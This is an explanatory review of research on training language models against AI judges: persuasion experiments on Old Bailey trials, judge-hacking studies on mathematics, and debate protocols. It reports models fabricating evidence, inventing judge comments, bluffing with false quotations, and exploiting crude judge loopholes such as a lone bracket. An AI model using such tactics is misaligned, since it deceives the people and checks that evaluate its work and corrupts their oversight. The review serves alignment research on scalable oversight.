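Wei and colleagues rewarded persuasion directly, using records of 1,221 criminal trials held at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. A small model played the prosecutor and had three turns to convince a larger model, which played a juror. The prosecutor's reward was the juror's final probability of conviction minus the initial one, plus a small bonus for using the required format. The prosecutor had a fixed list of evidence for each case, so the researchers could tell when it made something up.

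Before training, a prosecutor with 4 billion parameters raised a juror's probability of guilt from 10% to 59% on average. After 100 training steps, it raised it from 10% to 96% on the same trials with the same evidence. A move from 10% to 59% implies a likelihood ratio of about 13 for the prosecutor's case, and a move from 10% to 96% implies about 216. The trained prosecutor may have presented the real evidence better, but it also invented more than six claims per trial, compared with about one before training.

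It also distorted real evidence more often and put more pressure on the juror, with phrases such as "I urge you to update your belief". Outside the courtroom, the trained models invented more claims when they played a house seller or a nutritionist, roles they had never trained on. Cheng and You likewise found that persuasive skill learned against one model worked on others.

Wei and colleagues compared 8,800 conversations to see why training favoured these tactics, adjusting for differences between cases and between models. The tactics most strongly associated with large shifts in the juror's belief included misrepresenting evidence, inventing evidence and pressing the juror to change its belief, as well as some honest tactics, such as logical argument. The reward did not distinguish the honest tactics from the others, so training could strengthen whichever the model found most easily.

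An advocate may not be able to tell a judge which of its claims are true. Wei and colleagues asked models about claims that the models had invented. As training went on, the inventions became more obvious, but the models became worse at recognising them. They did worse still when asked in the middle of the trial, in their role as prosecutor. Some of the inventions were therefore probably mistakes rather than deliberate lies, so a sincere advocate may still be wrong.

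Teaching the models to detect fabrications did not reliably stop them from fabricating. The best results came from combining instructions about acceptable tactics, a small amount of training on honest examples and a penalty for dishonest tactics. With all three, the small models balanced persuasiveness and honesty about as well as the much more capable GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5.

The penalty depends on someone noticing the dishonesty. Another model could compare each claim with a fixed list of evidence, but a developer reading about a patch has no such list. The auditing model had also played the juror. It could apparently identify invented claims when told to look for them, even though it had moved towards conviction as a juror.

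### What happens to the judge's approval

The Old Bailey experiment measured belief but not whether the defendant was guilty. Wang's experiments on judge hacking used school arithmetic problems with known answers, so they show how reliably a judge's approval indicates a correct solution before and after training. Each judge saw a problem and a solution but not the right answer, and the model's reward depended on how confident the judge was that the solution was correct.

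Wang set each judge's threshold so that it accepted 80% of right answers at the start. The table gives his results for a model with half a billion parameters and the likelihood ratios they imply. The final ratios assume that the judge accepted every right answer by the end, so the true ratios may be lower.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before and after training | Likelihood ratio of acceptance before | Likelihood ratio after, at most | Model's accuracy on new problems |
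|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 45%, then 99% | 1.8 | 1.01 | 33%, then 9% |
| Qwen, 3 billion | 27%, then 86% | 3.0 | 1.2 | 33%, then 25% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 16%, then 47% | 5.0 | 2.1 | 33%, then 33% |
| OLMo, 7 billion | 27%, then 89% | 3.0 | 1.1 | 33%, then 21% |

The judges did not change during training. A developer who measured the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge before the advocates were trained would have concluded that its approval tripled the odds that an answer was right. By the end of training, its approval barely changed those odds.

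Most of the wrong answers that fooled the judges were fluent solutions, not obvious tricks. In one that the strongest judge accepted, the model correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but then gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

Wang wanted to know whether a judge is fooled sooner because the model is more capable than the judge or because the judge itself is poor. In one pair of experiments, the judge with the larger advantage over its model was fooled about 2.6 times sooner, which counts against the first explanation. Judges that were initially better at telling right answers from wrong ones were also fooled less deeply. But Wang had only 12 combinations of model and judge, too few to separate the two explanations statistically, and almost all the judges were at least as large as the models they judged. Size alone was a poor guide to how well a judge would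 hold up, as the two 7-billion-parameter judges in the table show.

The smallest model also learned slowly. It made no detectable gain even when rewarded for right answers instead of the judge's approval, so the judge does not fully explain its failure to improve. The judge does help explain the collapse to 9%, because the same model finished at 32% when rewarded for right answers.

### Which weakness a model finds first

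A judge may have many weaknesses, and training does not necessarily find the worst one first. A model can learn a trick only if it sometimes tries the trick and the judge rewards it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combine these two conditions in a quantity they call exposure:

exposure = answers per training step × how often the model uses the trick × how often the judge accepts it

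Suppose a model writes 256 answers at each step. A trick that appears in 1% of the answers and works on the judge 60% of the time is rewarded about 1.5 times per step. A trick that appears in 0.1% of the answers and always works is rewarded only about 0.26 times per step. The model should therefore learn the first trick sooner, even though the judge accepts it less often.

The tricks in the experiment were crude. Some judges accepted a lone opening bracket, or the words "Thought process:" with nothing after them, as the correct solution to a mathematics problem. Models started to exploit a trick in 12 of the main runs. The first trick they exploited was the one with the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the one the judge accepted most often in only six.

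Lyu and colleagues had to plant these tricks in the models' earlier training data, because the original model used them only 19 times in 174,760 answers. Models without planted tricks did not learn to exploit the judge within 300 steps. That is reassuring about short runs, but a model that is trained longer or is more inventive could still find tricks that were rare at first.

The models exploited judges only on hard problems. The training method compares several answers to the same problem and reinforces those that earn more reward than the others. Many honest answers to an easy problem earn the reward, so an answer that tricks the judge gains little, but on a hard problem it may be the only answer that earns anything. Developers want a judge's help mainly on hard problems, so they would be training models on the problems where the judge's weaknesses matter most.

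A developer can measure how vulnerable the judge is to a trick before training begins, but only if she has thought of that trick. The tricks a model favors can also change during training. In some runs, the model learned one trick first, then switched to another that the judge accepted more often.

### The first trained debaters

An opponent might expose such tricks before the judge rewards them. In *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, Radhakrishnan (2023) trained versions of Claude 2 to argue for opposite answers to questions about a story the judge could not see. Each advocate wrote one opening statement without seeing the other's, and a program verified the quotations. The winning argument received a reward, and the losing one received an equal penalty.

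Radhakrishnan trained the judge at the same time by showing it the right answers. Its accuracy on new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. A judge that was trained the same way but never saw the arguments stayed at about 67%, so the first judge had not simply learned to guess better from the questions.

The improvement may have come from training the judge instead of the advocates. Advocates won more often as training went on, but debates between stronger advocates did not clearly lead to better verdicts. When one advocate was stronger, the judge's accuracy depended heavily on whether that advocate was arguing for the right answer. Training the judge reduced this problem but did not eliminate it.

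A year later, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reported the first improvement in verdicts from training the advocates. The researchers also used a hidden story and gave each advocate an even chance of defending the wrong answer. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael reported that debate was the only protocol they tested in which stronger advocates made the judge significantly more accurate.

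Both experiments relied on the advocates having information that the judge lacked, and on quotations that the judge could trust. They also assigned the answers that the advocates defended, so they could test whether training improved the arguments but not whether it taught a model to give better answers.

### A critic that earns what the proposer loses

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues tested whether debate improves the answers themselves. A proposer solved a competition mathematics problem, and a critic commented on the solution. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read both and judged whether the final answer was right. The proposer and the critic were the same version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with different instructions. Training changed this model but not the judge.

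The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes went to the proposer, it earned 0.75 and the critic earned 0.25. The two rewards always added up to 1, so one could raise its reward only by lowering the other's. Both could reason before they wrote, and neither the opponent nor the judge saw that reasoning.

For comparison, Kenton and colleagues trained the proposer without a critic, and also trained it with a program that checked its answers against the right ones. The judge could solve about 66% of the problems itself. The proposer started slightly below this level and soon passed it. The table shows the highest accuracy it reached on problems it had not trained on:

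| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge, with no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge, after a critique | 74.7% |
| Known right answers | 77.3% |

Relying on the judge alone lowered the model's peak performance by 4.7 points, and adding a critic recovered 2.1 of them, or about 45%. The gain is small. Kenton and colleagues calculate a probability of more than 99% that debate had the higher peak, but they acknowledge that this figure is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

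Without a critic, the judge kept giving higher rewards after accuracy peaked, even as accuracy fell. With one, accuracy stayed near its peak and the judge's verdicts remained reliable for much longer. Staying near the peak is more useful than briefly reaching it, because a developer who doesn't know the right answers can't tell when accuracy peaks and so can't stop training there.

The comparison is weakened by differences in how quickly the model could learn. To keep the debate runs stable, Kenton and colleagues made each adjustment to the model a quarter as large, and only about half of the training examples taught it to propose solutions. A model that learns more slowly may take longer to learn to fool the judge, with or without a critic.

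Slower learning probably isn't the whole explanation. The proposer in the debate runs stopped improving about 40% of the way through training, but it still did not adopt the unopposed model's tricks. An extra round of debate also kept a weaker judge reliable for longer, which is hard to explain by the size of the adjustments. Training the unopposed model equally slowly would give a clearer answer.

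### What the models learned to write

The unopposed proposer learned to follow its solutions with made-up comments from the judge or from a nonexistent critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions included such comments, and by 60%, almost all of them did.

In one problem, a boss adds nine letters to a pile during the day, in order, and a secretary always types the one on top. The secretary has typed letter 8 by lunchtime, and the model had to work out how many typing orders are possible after lunch. It answered 128, assuming that letter 9 would always be typed first after lunch. The right answer is 704, because the secretary may already have typed letter 9, or it may arrive later in the afternoon. The model then wrote that the critic "can't find flaws", that the judge would find the logic clean and that this was an "easy win". The real judge repeated the model's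 reasoning and accepted the answer.

During training, the judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The judge hadn't changed, so the model must have learned to write solutions that discouraged careful checking.

With a critic present, the proposer did not develop these habits, although it still skipped steps and occasionally claimed a problem was flawed. The critic learned to point out steps the proposer had actually skipped. In one debate, the proposer found the smallest value that satisfied a necessary condition and assumed it was achievable. The critic replied that at this value an equation had only one real solution, while the problem needed three. The judge could work through this specific objection, and it correctly rejected the answer.

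The critic also learned to nitpick, for instance by complaining that a problem did not say whether its numbers had to be real. This seldom won a majority of the eight votes, but it sometimes won one or two, which earned the critic part of the reward.

Kenton and colleagues told the critic to be an "Honest Broker" and to confirm correct solutions. Early in training it often did, but by the end it rarely conceded and behaved the same way as a critic explicitly told to attack. So if an advocate's reward favours something other than honesty, an instruction to be honest is little reason to trust its arguments more.

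Rewards could also override instructions to give wrong answers. In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues told the proposer to argue convincingly for wrong answers. At first it did, sometimes clumsily, writing in one solution, "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". With training, it stopped following the instruction and its accuracy reached nearly the usual peak, apparently because right answers were easier to defend. But this is a mild test, because a model that has been told to deceive has no settled habit of deception to unlearn.

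### A weaker judge and a bolder critic

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning step by step and limiting its explanation to fewer than 50 words. It could no longer solve most problems on its own, so it depended more on the debate.

The critic responded by bluffing. It made up quotations from the proposer's solution, falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the question, and used bold type and capital letters for emphasis. The weakened judge was easily swayed, although it could see the proposer's solution and a simple search would have exposed the false quotations. A quotation checker like Khan and colleagues' would have dealt with those quotations, but not with the false claims about what the question meant.

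Letting the proposer reply made the judge more reliable. With this extra turn, the proposer trained by the weakened judge became almost as accurate as the one trained by the ordinary judge without a reply. The judge's explanations also dealt more with the mathematics. But the proposer used capital letters and accusations of its own, so its replies were not a model of honest argument.

A further experiment suggests that the critic could assess solutions better than it could convey its assessments to the judge. When Kenton and colleagues rewarded it for classifying solutions correctly, it learned reasonably well. When they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. They suggest that the judge's votes may have been too inconsistent to learn from, or that the judge was too hard to persuade. If the judge was too hard to persuade, the result shows a drawback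 of discounting arguments too heavily, since a critic gets little reward for finding the truth when its arguments don't change the judge's verdict.

### Why the critic needed a word limit

These results all come from debates with short critiques. In preliminary runs without a length limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, and the proposer's accuracy collapsed. The judge tended to believe whatever took more words to explain. Kenton and colleagues therefore limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and reduced the reward of a critic that exceeded the limit. They believe that, at least with current models, debate training leads to judge hacking by default unless developers restrict the advocates in a similar way.

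The judge was also warned to ignore persuasive language, and to examine critiques carefully because the critic was "instructed to find flaws, even if the solution is correct". There was no unwarned judge for comparison, so the warning may have helped somewhat, but it did not protect the judge from long critiques or the weakened judge from bluffs. Limiting what the critic could write worked better than warning the judge.

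The 150-word limit also has a drawback, because a critic can point to one wrong step but may not have room to explain a subtle mistake to a judge who knows less. Even with the limit, the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated the debate, although the proposer's accuracy held up. A critic that speaks last also has an advantage, because it can tailor its attack to a finished solution, while the proposer has to anticipate every possible attack.

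Kenton and colleagues argue in an accompanying post that the critic doesn't have to be honest. They compare it to a defence attorney who argues as strongly as possible whatever the truth. Developers would keep only the proposer's first answer in deployment, so they can tolerate a dishonest critic if it makes the proposer more careful. Kenton and colleagues admit, though, that the critic's capital letters and talk of a "catastrophic" flaw fell short of this ideal.

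Other restrictions did not help. Showing the judge two solutions and asking for the better one led to faster judge hacking, because the judge's preferences depended on more than correctness. Requiring the unopposed proposer to write in short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy and did not stop accuracy from declining later.

Researchers disagree about whether the critic also needs to be trained. In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs, a fixed critic was no better than having no critic. In *RLAC*, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a critic trained alongside the model it criticised worked better than a fixed one, in a system that also verifies output. Arcadia Alignment gained little from selecting more damaging critiques, but that experiment involved no training. A proposer trained for a long time against a fixed critic may learn to exploit the critic as well as the judge.

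### Better answers and worse verdicts

In *RL on Debate Games Shows Proposal Accuracy Uplift Alongside Judge Hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with a less reassuring result. Copies of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model debated competition mathematics problems, and the judge was either a much smaller Llama model or another copy of the Qwen model. In the shorter version of the debate, the critic responded once to the proposer's solution. The longer version added a reply from the proposer and a second response from the critic.

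The proposer's answers became more accurate in every run. With the weak judge, debate did better than training without a critic and worse than training on known answers. With the strong judge, the methods gave similar results.

In the longer debates, however, the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. It had also learned to say in its opening turn that a solution appeared correct, then attack it in its last turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The weak judge's verdicts worsened sharply after the first 50 training steps, and the strong judge's worsened more slowly.

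It may seem odd that a proposer could learn from such bad verdicts. The explanation is that the training method compares eight attempts at the same problem. The proposer can learn as long as its right answers win more often than its wrong ones, even if both usually lose. The following invented figures assume that 90 of every 100 solutions are right:

| Situation | Right solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Correct verdicts | Extra reward for being right |
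|---|---|---|---|---|
| The proposer has learned to fool the judge | 98% | 94% | 89% | 0.04 |
| The critic wins most debates | 30% | 5% | 37% | 0.25 |
| The critic wins every debate | 0% | 0% | 10% | 0 |

The judge is right far more often in the first row than in the second, but the second gives the proposer a much stronger incentive to find right answers. In the last row, nothing the proposer writes makes any difference, so it has nothing to learn from. Kenton and colleagues' runs with no word limit may have come close to this.

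In the table, when the critic wins most debates, an acceptance has a likelihood ratio of 6 in favour of the solution, because the critic gets most wrong solutions rejected. A rejection has a ratio of only about 1.4 against the solution. When the proposer has learned to fool the judge, an acceptance has a ratio of 1.04, so it is almost no evidence that the solution is correct. A developer therefore has to know which advocate has learned to exploit the judge before she can decide which verdicts to discount.

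### Explaining the difference

Wells and colleagues give two reasons for the critic's behaviour. The critic gains whenever the judge rejects a solution, so it has no incentive to be honest, and it speaks last. Both probably contributed, but neither can explain why the judge did better in Kenton and colleagues' main debates, where the critic had the same incentive and also spoke last.

Kenton and colleagues emphasise the difficulty of the problems. They argue that the model in Wells and colleagues' experiment could already solve most of its problems, which led the researchers to handicap it by limiting its reasoning. Easy problems could also make the critic's training worse. If 95% of solutions are right, the critic can win honestly in only one debate in 20 and has to bluff to win the others. In Kenton and colleagues' runs, about a quarter of the answers were still wrong even at the proposer's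 best, so the critic could win more often by finding real mistakes. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it by changing only the difficulty.

The strength of the judge matters too. Judge hacking was slower with the stronger judge in Wells and colleagues' experiment and worse with the weakened judge in the other. But even the stronger judge, which was almost perfect at the start, increasingly rejected correct solutions.

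The length of the critiques is the best-supported explanation. Wells and colleagues allowed up to 768 tokens (roughly 550 words) per turn and gave the critic two turns in their longer debates. Kenton and colleagues allowed at most 150 words in one turn, and found that the critic dominated when they removed the limit. Because they removed it within a single experiment, differences in models and problems cannot account for that change. Repeating the longer debates with a 150-word limit would strengthen the evidence.

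Chance may also have played a part, since Wells and colleagues report only one run of each type. They had also spent more effort improving the instructions for debate than those for the unopposed proposer. They present their results as an illustration and do not claim to have shown that one method is better.

### Tasks without an answer key

Mathematics problems let researchers count mistakes, but they also make the judge's work easier. The ordinary judge in Kenton and colleagues' experiment could solve about two-thirds of the problems without help, so when it distrusted both sides, it could try to work out the answer itself. A judge assessing a research plan or a program's long-term maintainability often cannot. There may be no single right answer, and a false argument may be much harder to tell from a sound one.

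The verdicts also depended only on the final answer, so a solution with a serious error could still deserve to win if the error didn't affect the result. The judge therefore could not settle a debate just by confirming that the critic had found a mistake, which is possible in the protocols with mathematical guarantees. Debates about whole arguments might suit a weak judge better, but the experiment did not test them.

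The judge and the advocates were also closely related models. A person judging a far more capable system might make different mistakes, and so might an older model with a different design. Kenton and colleagues consider their setup realistic in one respect, because they expect developers to use current models to judge the next generation. People cannot quickly judge even one attempt at a task when it runs to millions of tokens.

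One proposal for tasks without known answers is to use a more powerful model that takes no part in the training to estimate the truth. This could reveal that a weak judge had been fooled, but not that the judge and the stronger model shared a blind spot.

Judge hacking may also carry over to new problems more readily than mathematical skill. When Kenton and colleagues trained a model on a fifth of the problems, its ability to persuade the judge generalised better than its ability to solve problems did. They suggest that a judge has much the same weaknesses on every question, while mathematical skills are more specific. If so, a few exploitable questions in a training set could affect a model's behaviour on all the others.

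Researchers have only begun to test more elaborate protocols with this kind of training. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou used reinforcement learning to test prover-estimator debate, in which one model states probabilities for the other's claims, on reasoning about long texts. They describe the outcome as a study of misaligned incentives, even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory.

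There is little sign that companies already train their products this way, and no documented case of a leading company using debate in production, although a company could do so without announcing it. Kenton and colleagues call their work an encouraging early step and do not claim that Google DeepMind uses debate to train its released models. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that developers use self-play, in which a model trains against itself, mainly to produce training data for weaker models.
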